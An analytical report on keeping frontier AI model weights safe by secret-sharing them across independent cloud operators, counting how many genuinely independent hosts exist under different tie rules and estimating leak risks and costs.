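Suppose Amazon runs a developer's model unencrypted, and the developer then gives Amazon one share of the same weights. Amazon's share is 9, but it can already read the weight itself, 7, in its own machines' memory. It doesn't need the other host's share, 8, however independent that host is.

The developer would also pay for dozens of times as many chips as ordinary inference needs, without making the weights any harder for Amazon to copy.

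A company that already has the weights, such as Amazon, could still be useful as the dealer. It would gain nothing by colluding with one host to recover them, which is the usual worry about a dealer. Amazon could leak the weights to a host, but it could do that without being the dealer. Two other companies would still have to hold the shares.

The problem applies to each model separately, so Amazon can hold a share of a developer's next model if that model has never been on Amazon's machines unencrypted. But training on secret shares is far too slow for a frontier model, so whoever operates the training cluster has had the unencrypted weights on its machines, and the developer cannot prove that no copy remains. Anthropic could avoid this by training on the chips it is buying, if it also runs the site.

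An updated version of an old model is also a poor candidate. If the update changes the weights only slightly, a company with the old copy already has most of the new version's value.

A cloud that runs the model under confidential computing is a less clear case, because copying the weights would take a physical attack or a flaw in the chip. An owner that trusts this protection could accept the cloud as a host, but would then have less reason to use secret sharing.

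### Striking out hosts for one developer

A developer that trained its model on Google's machines and serves it unencrypted from Google and Amazon might want additional hosts that cannot copy the model. It would start with the eleven operators that rent out chips and may have enough of them for a commercial service.

| Operator | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Strike out | Has had the unencrypted model since training |
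| Amazon | Strike out | Runs the unencrypted model for customers |
| SpaceX | Strike out unless Google can rule it out | Rents machines to Google, which may have run the model on them |
| Microsoft | Keep, but only in its own buildings | Could otherwise run its share on the other host's machines |
| CoreWeave | Keep, but not with Microsoft | Received two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft |
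| Nebius, Nscale, Lambda | Keep, with Microsoft only if it names its sites | Rent machines to Microsoft |
| Oracle | Keep | Its rental to Microsoft is ending |
| Crusoe | Keep, but not with Oracle in Abilene | Built Oracle's site there |
| Fluidstack | Keep | Its tie to Google no longer matters |

Fluidstack stays on the list even though Google guarantees some of its rent, because Google already has this model's weights and would gain nothing from Fluidstack's share. A host's ties to any other company that already has the weights can be ignored for the same reason. The guarantee would be a concern for a new model that Google had never held, if Google were the other host.

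The SpaceX decision depends on how Google uses the capacity it rents, so the developer has to ask its current clouds the same questions it asks future hosts. Google may also have used other neoclouds' machines. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* lists Google and Microsoft among the biggest customers of companies that rent out AI chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rule out more operators than this developer would. Six operators are known to rent out chips and to have at least 86,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI already uses all of them except SpaceX, and Anthropic uses all except Oracle. If every supplier runs its customer's current model, OpenAI would be left with SpaceX and Anthropic with Oracle, and each would have to look for its second host among the smaller neoclouds.

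## How many independent hosts remain

Eleven operators rent out AI chips and may have enough of them for a commercial service: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX, Crusoe, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack. To count how many are independent of one another, the model owner can look for the largest set in which no two operators have a tie. This is called a maximum independent set in graph theory, where each operator is a point and each tie is a line between two points. Eleven operators have only 2,048 subsets, so a computer can check them all in an instant.

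Suppose Microsoft has lines to CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and those four have none to one another. The largest set of independent hosts is then those four. An owner that starts by choosing Microsoft because it is the biggest gets one host from these five companies instead of four.

Two operators can also be tied through a company that is not itself a candidate. If Nvidia owned most of both Nebius and Lambda, it could order each to hand over its share of the weights. The weights' owner therefore also draws a line connecting two operators when the same third company has a strong enough tie to both.

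### Which ties count as a line

Bank supervisors limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower, so they need a similar test for when several borrowers count as one. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures* rules, a company controls another if it has more than 50 percent of the votes. A bank must also check whether a company depends on another that provides at least 50 percent of its annual receipts. A guarantee matters only if a claim would probably bankrupt the guarantor, and a claim for the $4.6 billion of Fluidstack's rent that Google guarantees would not come close to bankrupting Google.

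Supervisors want to know whether two borrowers would fail together, but a model owner cares about whether two shares could leak together. For example, a contractor with access to both companies' servers could copy both shares, though it would matter little to a lender. The rules below use the supervisors' two 50 percent cut-offs and add access to machines. The 20 percent cut-off for stakes is the level at which accountants usually presume significant influence.

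| Rule | What counts as a tie |
|---|---|
| Control only | More than half of the votes, or the same chief executive |
| Strong ties | Control; machines or buildings of one operator that might hold the other's share; a stake of 20 percent or more; a customer that provides half or more of annual revenue |
| Any tie | All of the above; any smaller stake; any guarantee; any capacity that one cloud company rents from another and could resell |

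When outsiders don't know whether one operator's machines would hold the other's share, the strong-ties rule assumes that they might. No rule counts stakes held by index funds. Customers that rent chips only for their own models count only if they reach the 50 percent cut-off, because Anthropic and OpenAI would otherwise link most of the operators. Applying the rules to company disclosures and press reports produces these lines.

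| Operators | Tie | Rule that counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft with CoreWeave | Microsoft provided two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue and rents its machines | Strong ties |
| Microsoft with Nebius, Nscale and Lambda | Microsoft rents machines on which it might put a customer's share | Strong ties |
| Google with SpaceX | Google rents machines on which it might put a customer's share | Strong ties |
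| Oracle with Crusoe | Crusoe built Oracle's Abilene site | Strong ties |
| Google with Fluidstack | Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent | Any tie |
| SpaceX with Fluidstack | Google has a tie to both | Any tie |
| CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe with one another | Nvidia has invested in all five | Any tie |

The table omits Microsoft's rental of Oracle chips for its search engine because that rental is ending. Including it would not change any of the results.

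### From eleven to four

| Rule | Lines among the 55 pairs | Largest independent set | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | 0 | 11 | All of them |
| Strong ties | 6 | 8 | Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda, Fluidstack |
| Any tie | 18 | 4 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle |

If only control counts, no operator is excluded. The strong-ties rule excludes Microsoft, either Google or SpaceX, and either Oracle or Crusoe.

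If any tie between two hosts means they aren't independent, the owner can have at most four independent hosts. The four hyperscalers that rent out chips form one such set. No neocloud can join them, because CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda have ties to Microsoft, Crusoe has one to Oracle, and SpaceX and Fluidstack have ties to Google. The owner could replace Oracle with Crusoe or Microsoft with Lambda, but would still have four hosts.

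Nvidia's investments account for ten of the 18 lines, but if Nvidia sold its stakes, the number of independent hosts under this rule would stay at four, because Microsoft rents from four of the same five companies. Removing Microsoft's ties instead would raise the number only to five. If neither company had ties to the neoclouds, it would be eight.

The count of eight under the strong-ties rule is less certain because it depends on facts that operators do not publish. If Microsoft, Google and Oracle each promised to keep the share in their own buildings and away from the other host's staff, only the tie between Microsoft and CoreWeave would remain, and the count would rise to ten. If Microsoft also provided half of the revenue of Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, it would link those three and CoreWeave to one another, and the count would fall to five. The count would also fall to five if the cut-off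 for stakes were 10 percent and Nvidia held that much of each of the five neoclouds it has invested in. Nvidia owns roughly a tenth of CoreWeave but has not published its percentage of Lambda, Nscale or Crusoe.

The list of ties is probably incomplete. For example, some operators may use the same contractor to administer their servers. Dauterman and colleagues note that on blockchains, companies such as Blockdaemon run computers for many supposedly separate participants, so a thief who breaks into one such company could gain control of a significant fraction of the network. Discovering another tie can never enlarge the largest set of independent operators, so the counts are upper limits for these eleven operators.

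The owner may also worry about chains of ties. For example, Nvidia has a stake in Crusoe, which built a site for Oracle, though neither fact gives Nvidia any hold over Oracle. If the owner still treats all companies connected by a chain as one group, five groups remain under the strong-ties rule and three if any tie counts. Those three are Amazon alone, Google with SpaceX and Fluidstack, and the other seven together.

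### Whether Nvidia links its customers

The count falls furthest if sharing a chip supplier counts as a tie. All eleven operators buy from Nvidia, so only one independent host would remain under any of the rules. If the Nvidia tie applies to every operator except Google and Amazon, which run large numbers of chips of their own design, at most three independent hosts remain: Google, Amazon and one of the other nine.

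Whether to draw these lines depends on what the owner fears. One fear is that Nvidia would threaten to withhold chips until two operators handed over their shares. The Basel rules allow a bank to treat two borrowers as separate if one could find other business partners in time. Microsoft and Oracle might pass that test, because they already use some AMD chips and can borrow without Nvidia. CoreWeave would fail it, because its contracts require Nvidia chips. But collecting two shares this way would be hard, so treating Nvidia's supply of chips like ownership seems too strict.

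A flaw in the chips or their software could also let one attacker into both hosts. This risk does not depend on anyone's intentions, and it applies to Google and Amazon too. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that racks of its new Vera Rubin system were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. If an owner rents these racks from two of the five, both shares are on machines of the same design. The attacker would still have to reach both sets of machines, but would need to find only one flaw.

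The owner can deal with this by choosing different chips for each share. Dauterman and colleagues recommend a different kind of secure hardware for each party, but note that so few companies make such hardware that a system with many parties would have to repeat some of them. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for searching private documents with two servers, describes how the messaging app Signal runs its key-recovery service on secure hardware from different platforms so that it does not have to trust a single manufacturer. A model owner could do the same by putting one share on AMD chips or Google's TPUs, although the fastest software for computing on shares has so far run on Nvidia chips.

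### Counting for a model that clouds already run

The counts so far apply to a new model that no cloud has held unencrypted. If suppliers already run a developer's model, the developer must first exclude them, and can then ignore the remaining hosts' ties to them.

| Model owner | Control only | Strong ties | Any tie | Nvidia links all but Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model that no cloud has held | 11 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
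| Developer that trained at Google and also serves its model from Amazon | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI, current models | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic, current models | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The second row excludes SpaceX as well as Google and Amazon, because Google rents machines from SpaceX and may have run the model on them. If Google can rule that out, the first three counts in that row rise to nine, seven and four. The OpenAI row excludes Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. The Anthropic row excludes Google, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nscale, which has contracted to host Anthropic but is behind schedule. The OpenAI counts may be too high, because Microsoft may have run OpenAI's models on machines it rents from Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Excluding those three too would leave only SpaceX, Crusoe and Fluidstack.

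The last column is the most worrying for these developers, because all three have already given their weights to Google and Amazon, the two operators best placed to refuse Nvidia. Microsoft and Oracle are the next best placed. Anthropic can still use Oracle, but OpenAI can use neither, so it would have to accept the risk for its current models or wait for a new model.

### What market shares leave out

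Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chain bottlenecks, defines the index as the sum of the squares of each company's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value.

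Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned 25 percent of the world's AI chips, Microsoft 17.5, Amazon 12.5, Meta 11 and Oracle 5. Squaring these shares and the known shares of CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla, then adding them up, gives a concentration index of about 1,260, which corresponds to about eight equal owners. The index omits owners whose shares are unknown, so the equivalent number of equal owners is at most about eight.

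The strong-ties rule also leaves eight operators, but this is a coincidence. The index includes Meta, which does not yet rent out chips. If Nvidia bought 20 percent of every neocloud, the index would stay the same, but the count of independent hosts under the strong-ties rule would fall from eight to five. The index would rise if Microsoft doubled its fleet, although no operator's independence would have changed.

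Applying the index to relationships instead of chips still does not show whether two particular organizations depend on the same third one, which a model owner needs to know. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates the index for a network of organizations by counting how many relationships each one has. For the 740 organizations in computing and hardware, the result corresponds to about 18 equal participants, though the paper says that measuring by revenue would probably show more concentration. This figure describes only how unevenly relationships are spread.

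Blockchain researchers use the Nakamoto coefficient, which is the smallest number of participants who together control a majority of a network. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) sets the line at 51 percent, because participants with that much power can decide which transactions the network records. The coefficient for AI chips would be three, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon own about 55 percent. But a thief could rebuild the weights without controlling a majority of the world's chips, because each host holds one share whether it has a hundred thousand chips or five million. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) raises a broader objection that the coefficient measures how much each participant holds but leaves out the dependencies between them.

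*Advancing Blockchain Scalability* (2024) comes closer to what the model owner needs. It assigns the computers that check transactions to small committees, and counts how many owners, data centres or countries it would take to control a given fraction of a committee. To control one third of a committee of 13, an attacker needs five members. That means corrupting five owners if each has only one member, but three could be enough if an owner may have up to two. The method assumes that each computer belongs to one owner and one country, so that the groups never overlap. AI operators' groups do overlap, since CoreWeave has ties to both Microsoft and Nvidia.

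### How many groups a scheme needs

Let t be the largest number of shares that reveal nothing about the weights, so that any t + 1 shares reveal them. One company could collect all the shares held by a linked group of hosts, so no linked group may hold more than t shares.

Three hosts with replicated shares have t = 1, because any two can rebuild the weights. Protocols of this kind need at least 2t + 1 hosts. A group of linked hosts can safely hold at most t shares, so two groups can hold at most 2t, and at least one share must go to a third group. Signing up more hosts from the same two groups does not help, because with 101 hosts and t = 50, one group would always hold at least 51 shares.

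*MIRROR* (2026) reaches the same limit for a different problem, in which AI agents send each message over several routes and trust the version that most routes deliver. This method is guaranteed to withstand one corrupt group only if that group has fewer than half of the routes. *MIRROR* also points out that two providers may resell the same infrastructure, so two groups that appear separate may be one. It did not test how common this is, because all the routes in its experiments ran over one shared system.

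For a large class of protocols, distributing the shares unequally does not remove the need for three groups. Smith and Stiglic (1998), in *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q² adversary structures*, define an adversary structure as the list of all coalitions that a protocol can tolerate. If the list includes Microsoft and CoreWeave acting together, it also includes each of them alone. Hirt and Maurer proved the main result in 1997, and Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer cite it in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (1999). If corrupt hosts only read what they receive, the hosts can compute every function with unconditional security, meaning that no amount of computing power helps the thief, if and only if no two coalitions on the list together include all the hosts. If all the hosts belong to two linked groups, this condition fails, because the protocol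 has to tolerate either group and together they include everyone.

If hosts might also send false messages, the owner needs four groups, because no three coalitions may together include all the hosts. Fitzi and colleagues note that three groups are enough if the hosts can reliably broadcast the same message to everyone and the owner accepts a tiny probability of error.

Schemes that require every share need only two groups, because a group holding all but one of the shares still learns nothing. This is consistent with the theorem because two hosts must either rely on an outside dealer or make their own triples with cryptography that a thief with unlimited computing power could break. The dealer must be independent of both hosts, so using one requires three independent parties.

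These minimums assume that the thief controls one linked group. An owner who fears that an attacker could break into two at once, such as Google's and Microsoft's, needs more groups. In a scheme with 2t + 1 hosts, any two groups must then hold at most t shares between them. Four groups would hold at most 2t shares in total, so the owner needs a fifth. If any tie between operators counts as a link, even a new model has fewer than five independent hosts among the eleven operators. The owner could instead use three independent hosts that must all contribute a share, but each would run the computation on a full-sized share.

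### What one tie does to the risk

To see how much independence matters, suppose three hosts hold replicated shares and each has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning that the thief gets its shares for whatever reason. The 5 percent is an assumption, not an estimate. The weights leak if at least two hosts are corrupt.

If the hosts are independent, the chance that exactly two are corrupt is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.7125 percent. The chance that all three are is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent. The chance that at least two are corrupt is therefore 0.725 percent, about a seventh of the 5 percent risk of giving the whole model to one host.

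If two of the three hosts always act together, they are either both honest or both corrupt. The weights leak whenever that pair is corrupt, which has a 5 percent probability. The third host makes no difference, so the owner pays for three hosts but gets the security of one.

Most ties are weaker than this. If the pair acts as one host 20 percent of the time and independently otherwise, the risk is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.725, or 1.58 percent, more than twice the risk with independent hosts.

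| Arrangement | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| One host with the whole model | 5% |
| Three replicated hosts, independent | 0.725% |
| Three replicated hosts, tie binds two of them 1% of the time | 0.77% |
| Three replicated hosts, tie binds two of them 20% of the time | 1.58% |
| Three replicated hosts, two always act together | 5% |
| Two additive hosts, independent | 0.25% |
| Two additive hosts, tie binds 20% of the time | 1.2% |
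| Five hosts, any three reveal the weights, independent | 0.12% |
| Five hosts, any three reveal the weights, two always act together | 0.725% |

The five-host rows show that extra hosts add little protection if they are not independent. If two of the five are permanently tied, the risk is 0.725 percent, the same as with three independent hosts. A second tied pair among the other three leaves the risk unchanged, because the five hosts then form three groups and any two groups are enough for a leak.

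A tie between hosts multiplies the risk of a leak by more when corruption is rare. If each host has only a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, three independent hosts leak with a probability of 0.03 percent. If two of them always act together, the probability rises to 1 percent, which is 34 times as high, compared with seven times in the example above. An owner that chooses its hosts for their good security therefore has even more reason to check the ties between them.

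If Nvidia could use its influence as a supplier to bring two hosts' shares together 1 percent of the time, the risk would rise from 0.725 to 0.77 percent, which hardly justifies ruling out nine operators. A flaw common to all three hosts that had a 1 percent chance of giving a thief all their shares would raise the risk more, to about 1.7 percent.

### Whether two or three hosts are enough

An owner needs only two or three hosts, so it may seem unimportant whether four or eleven independent operators exist. Many cryptographers would agree. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a design for evaluating decision trees on two servers, suggests running the servers on two clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, without telling either about the other. *Pura* (2025), a design for face recognition, calls collusion between competing clouds unrealistic, because a company that shared its secrets would be giving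 evidence to a competitor. *MORSE* (2024), a scheme for computing on shared data, makes a similar argument and adds that the competitor could use data privacy law against the company and take its customers.

*P²RAG* quotes a 2011 statement from Microsoft researchers that gives further reasons why companies might not collude. Collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against their business interests. Separate attackers who break into different systems may also have no opportunity to coordinate.

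These arguments are convincing for two rivals of similar strength. Amazon and Microsoft compete for the same customers, neither depends on the other, and no listed tie connects them. The owner of a new model could choose them today, so a shortage of independent hosts would not prevent a two-host scheme.

These arguments are weaker for other pairs of hosts. The argument in *MORSE* assumes that a company that receives a stolen share would rather report the other company than use the share. A neocloud that earns most of its revenue from the other host may not dare to report it. The arguments also address only collusion between the two companies, not a lender or contractor they share or a thief who steals from both. Keeping the hosts unaware of each other works in *Silent Guardians* because its servers do not need to communicate, but the hosts of a frontier model must exchange messages for every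 token. A competing developer would also gain far more from a frontier model than from a set of face images.

A shortage of independent operators matters more once the owner has to keep the arrangement running. The table shows how many would be left as spares if any tie between two operators meant they were not independent.

| Scheme | Independent parties needed | Spares for a new model (4 available) | Spares for current OpenAI or Anthropic models (3 available) |
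|---|---|---|---|
| Two hosts that make their own triples, or with the owner as dealer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two hosts with an outside dealer | 3 | 1 | 0, or 1 if the dealer already has the weights |
| Three replicated hosts | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Protection against false messages, without broadcast | 4 | 0 | One too few |

An owner with no spare independent host cannot replace one that raises its price, closes a site or goes bankrupt. The owner would have to stop the scheme or accept a host with a known tie.

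The hosts may also realize that the owner cannot replace them. If a scheme needs three hosts and only three are available, each can stop the service by refusing to renew its contract, so each can ask for a large part of what the arrangement is worth to the owner. CoreWeave raised its prices by a combined 37.5 percent in 2026 even though its customers had many other places to rent chips. The owner could still give up secret sharing and rely on confidential computing, which limits what the hosts can charge. One spare operator would help, but only if it had free chips when the owner needed them.

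A merger can reduce the count by at most one. If both merging companies were in the largest set of independent hosts, the owner keeps the combined company and loses one host. If only one was in the set, the owner can drop the combined company and keep the rest. Losing one host would be trivial with eleven independent operators, but with three it would rule out any scheme that needs three hosts.

A merger between operators that already have a tie may not reduce the count. If any tie counts, the count would stay at four if Microsoft bought CoreWeave but fall to three if it bought Oracle. A new investor or dominant customer can reduce the count more than a merger can, because it can link several operators at once. Under the strong-ties rule, the count would fall from eight to five if Microsoft became the main customer of three more neoclouds.

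Several hosts could also fail at the same time, since the same worry about Nvidia's financing hit CoreWeave, IREN and Nebius together in 2026. The Basel rules treat companies that would probably fail together as one borrower, even if neither controls the other. A model owner with shares of its weights at two such companies might have to find two replacements at once, while their other customers were also looking for chips.

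## Ways to enlarge the pool of hosts

An owner that treats any tie as disqualifying has at most four independent hosts for a new model, and at most three for a model that clouds already run. It can do some of the work itself so that it needs fewer outside companies, or arrange the work so that more companies can take it. Having more companies would mainly help a commercial service, because dozens of operators already have the roughly 150 chips that a slow service needs.

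### The owner as dealer

An owner that makes the hosts' one-time random material itself needs two independent companies instead of three, because it replaces the outside dealer. It can also make this material in advance. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020), the material depends on neither the weights nor the user's data, and the owner uploads the shares once per model. Users get weaker privacy, because the owner knows every mask and could read their requests if it also saw the messages between the hosts.

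*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the material the dealer prepares. The dealer draws a random mask for every number that passes from one step of the network to the next. If a step applies a function g, with mask r on its input and mask s on its output, the dealer makes a pair of keys for the function g(z − r) + s, where z is the masked input. Each host evaluates its key at z, and the two results add up to the masked output.

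The keys are long because of how they encode a function. The basic building block is a function that returns 1 at one secret point and 0 everywhere else. For an n-bit input, each host's key for this function has (n − 7) × 129 + 254 bits. With n = 64, that is 951 bytes for an eight-byte input. Gupta and colleagues therefore keep n small where they can. For GELU, a function that many models apply to every number in a layer, they use a table of 2^8 entries where an earlier system needed 2^50.

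Ma and colleagues measured the keys for a single request in SIGMA and in their own FuseFSS. The two time columns are for FuseFSS.

| Model | Input tokens | SIGMA keys | FuseFSS keys | Time to make keys | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 128 | 18 GB | 14 GB | 1.08 s | 1.15 s |
| GPT-2 | 128 | 15 GB | 12 GB | 0.99 s | 1.07 s |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 82 GB | 66 GB | 4.4 s | 5.1 s |
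| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 146 GB | 134 GB | 5.1 s | 8.9 s |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 175 GB | 160 GB | 6.6 s | 10.6 s |

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 256 GB of material for one request to LLaMA2-7B, more than 90 percent of it keys for point functions. SIGMA's keys for LLaMA-7B grow by about 1.6 GB per token, so they would reach a similar 247 GB at 128 tokens. The paper estimates that protecting against hosts that send false messages raises the material for BERT-Base from 17.1 GB to 37.6 GB.

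Making the keys took 57 to 94 percent as long as answering the request, so a dealer needs more than half as many chips as a host. This largely defeats the purpose of having the owner act as dealer. On the lower estimate for a commercial service, each host needs 7,300 chips for traffic that 100 chips could handle without protection. The owner would need at least 4,000 chips to act as dealer, and could instead use them to serve the unprotected model to 40 times as many customers on its own premises.

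An owner could generate keys at night on chips that would otherwise sit idle, then store the keys until the hosts need them. But a disk big enough for an 8.4 TB share of Mistral Large 4 would hold keys for only about 50 short requests to LLaMA-3.1-8B. The disks must also be fast. Huang and colleagues estimated that reading BERT-Base's keys at 1 GB per second would cut the hosts' online throughput to 12 percent of what it would otherwise be, while several drives reading a combined 10 GB per second would avoid almost all of that loss.

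Distance between hosts also increases energy use. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of 850 joules to send a gigabyte over a long-distance network. At the 1.5 million GB per second that a commercial service would need, the network alone would draw about 1.3 gigawatts.

### Other ways to fill the dealer's role

A cloud that already runs the model unencrypted can be the dealer instead. This is better for OpenAI or Anthropic than doing the work themselves, because clouds such as Amazon have the chips.

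The hosts can also work without a dealer. The table compares the arrangements for a model of about seven billion weights. The last two results come from Dong and colleagues, who tested different software on different machines, so the times show only the rough size of the gap.

| Who prepares the random material | Independent outside companies | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| An outside dealer | 3 | 8.9 s for 64 tokens, using 134 GB of keys |
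| The owner, or a cloud that already has the weights | 2 | The same, plus about 5 s of its chip time |
| The two hosts together | 2 | More than 13 minutes for one token |
| Nobody, because three hosts hold replicated shares | 3 | About 200 s for one token |

Chip designers might eventually remove the dealer. Xue and colleagues build on DFA, a design that puts a small protected unit beside the cache of each host's graphics chip. The two units verify each other, agree on a secret, and generate the keys on the spot. For BERT-Base, Xue and colleagues report that DFA cuts the material sent in advance from 17.1 GB to 0.1 GB, and the time on a local network from 18.8 seconds to 1.4. Their own version also handles hosts that cheat, but takes 2.7 times as long, according to a performance model rather than tests on a finished chip.

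The unit knows all the masks, so a host that broke into the unit on its own premises could unmask the weights. Xue and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope. They also concede that once the unit holds the masks, function secret sharing adds no more formal secrecy than computing the step directly inside the unit. An owner that would trust the unit could probably trust confidential computing too, and would need no second host.

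### The owner as a host

An owner that makes the random material can also keep one of two additive shares, so it needs only one outside host. With replicated shares among three hosts, an owner that acts as one host still needs two outside hosts, and they must be independent of each other because they can combine their shares.

The objection to the owner acting as dealer is even stronger here because a host needs more chips than a dealer. An owner with 7,300 chips would do better to run the model itself.

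Two cases need at most one outside host. An owner that wants only a safe backup can keep one share on its own disks and store the other with an outside company. No one computes on either share, so this costs little more than the disks. The second case is a customer who refuses to show its data to the owner. In *PermLLM* (2024), the model provider and the user run the computation between them, and a third party helps only with the preparation. The weights never leave the provider, so it needs no outside host, but the third party must not collude with the user. A hospital might pay the extra cost for this privacy, but the method doesn't help an owner that is short of chips.

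### Telecoms, governments and research centres

The list of eleven operators leaves out dozens of smaller neoclouds, businesses that buy chips to keep control of their data, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories, all of which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions. The table shows the potential recruits with published capacity, and how much of each fleet one host's part would take at the lower commercial estimate. It counts each planned chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

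| Operator | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Share of fleet for 7,300 chips | Serves commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | 25,000 running | 29% | Yes |
| Naver | 10,000 running | 73% | Yes |
| SoftBank | 10,000 running | 73% | Unclear |
| JUPITER (Jülich) | 23,536 running | 31% | Mainly research |
| Argonne | 275,000 planned | 3% | Mainly research |
| HUMAIN | Up to 1.5 million planned | Under 1% | Too early to say |

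None of those already running could supply 86,000 chips, the higher estimate. All of them could easily spare the 150 chips needed for a slow service, but so could dozens of neoclouds. A gain is more plausible at the lower commercial estimate, where Deutsche Telekom, Naver and SoftBank could raise the number of fully independent hosts from four to seven if the owner found no ties. Even this is optimistic, because Naver and SoftBank would have to give up most of their fleets.

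The owner of the weights would still need to check all of them. The German state funds Jülich and has long been a large shareholder in Deutsche Telekom, so those two may not be independent of each other. SoftBank's group includes SB Energy, and Nvidia supports SB Energy's Ohio campus through its guarantees to OpenAI. Companies own most "sovereign" projects, so the owner of the weights has to trace those companies' shareholders and lenders as it would for any neocloud.

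Public research centres have few commercial ties, and a company might get computing time at one for a published experiment on secret-shared inference. A long commercial contract seems unlikely, and the company could lose access whenever the centre's priorities changed.

Including clouds that use other makers' chips adds few hosts. The main clouds with Google, Amazon or AMD chips are already on the list. TensorWave would be new, though probably small. Including Huawei chips would add Chinese clouds, but a US developer that sent even one share of a frontier model to China would face legal and political objections, despite the mathematical guarantee that a single share reveals nothing about the weights.

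### Hosts without AI chips

An owner that can accept slow inference may not need hosts with AI chips. Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on three ordinary cloud servers, each with 128 processor threads and 1 TB of memory. Generating one token from an eight-token input took around 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of traffic. Function secret sharing also runs on ordinary processors, which have built-in instructions for AES encryption, the main computation in evaluating its keys. Gupta and colleagues found that SIGMA, which uses this method, was faster on processors than an older system, CrypTen, was on graphics chips.

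A replicated share of Mistral Large 4 would need 17 of these servers per host. If the time grew in proportion to the weights and the work divided perfectly, each token would take about half an hour with every expert running, and a 100-token answer would take about two days. It would take longer if the hosts were far apart, because the three servers in the test were in one cloud with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds.

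Many ordinary hosting companies, including some that have never bought an Nvidia chip, could supply 17 large servers. Using these companies is therefore the easiest way to find hosts outside Nvidia's influence, but it suits only a test or a few very valuable answers.

### Several small operators as one host

Several small operators could together act as one host, each storing that host's shares for some of the model's layers. If host A's shares of two weights in different layers are 9 and 4, one operator could store the 9 and another the 4. Splitting the 9 again into two random pieces would add another full-sized host instead of reducing how much each one stores.

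Four members could split the 150 chips of a slow service, each hosting about 38 chips in five servers. Deutsche Telekom, Naver, SoftBank and Voltage Park together have about 69,000 H100-equivalents. For a commercial-level service, one host's part would take about a tenth of that total on the lower estimate and more than all of it on the higher one.

The network traffic and delay within the group depend on how its members divide the model. If each member runs a block of consecutive layers, it sends its result to the next member once per token. That result is 128 KB, assuming 16,000 numbers per token between layers. Four members need three handovers, which add about a tenth of a second per token even over a long distance. If the members split each layer instead, they have to combine partial results at least twice per layer, which adds more than eight seconds per token with 60 layers and a round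 trip of 70 milliseconds. Dividing by layers is clearly better, although members sit idle unless several requests are in progress at once.

Most messages still travel between the two groups, since each member of group A runs the protocol with the member of group B that holds the same layers. The owner should therefore place these counterparts near each other, but members of the same group can be far apart.

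Members of the same group may have ties to one another, because host A's shares reveal nothing even when combined. An owner could put CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda in one group, even though Nvidia has invested in all four. But each member must be independent of every member of the other group. With two groups of four, the owner has 16 pairs to check, compared with one pair for two ordinary hosts. The owner could check only the four pairs that hold the same layers, but then it would have to repeat the checks whenever it moved layers between members.

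Grouping changes what a thief is likely to get. Suppose again that each company has an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt, and that the members of both groups split the layers the same way. Each quarter of the model then has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, chance of leaking, the same as the whole model has with two ordinary hosts. The chance that at least one quarter leaks rises to about 1 percent, while the chance that all four do becomes negligible. This would be an improvement if a quarter of the layers were worthless on its own, but it is probably worth something, because a thief could use it as a head start in training a copy.

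### Hosts on the same block

Putting hosts close together shortens the delays that make some pairs too slow, though it does not create new independent companies. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky et al., 2025) tested how fast two servers could run when cabled directly to each other, once with 10-gigabit network cards and once with 200-gigabit cards. The task was to multiply a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix by a list of 1,024 numbers, with one server supplying the matrix and the other the list. The paper tested two widely used programs, both of which assume that the servers follow the protocol.

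One program uses garbled circuits, in which one server encrypts the whole calculation bit by bit and the other works through it. Faster network cards alone made little difference, because the network was not the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues let the cards write directly into the other server's memory, bypassing the operating system, and then streamlined the program and its encryption. These changes together made the program about 4.5 times as fast. Removing the network, which made the answers wrong, gave no further speedup.

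The other program uses secret sharing, so it depends on many short exchanges. At first, it ran slower with direct memory access than with ordinary network software. Liu and colleagues then rewrote it to send each message immediately and to use one thread instead of several, because switching between threads took longer than waiting for the network. The rewritten program was about 10 times as fast as the original. They suggest that moving from a long-distance network to a fast local one could eventually bring up to a thousandfold speedup, but that figure assumes another, untested tenfold gain from using many processor cores.

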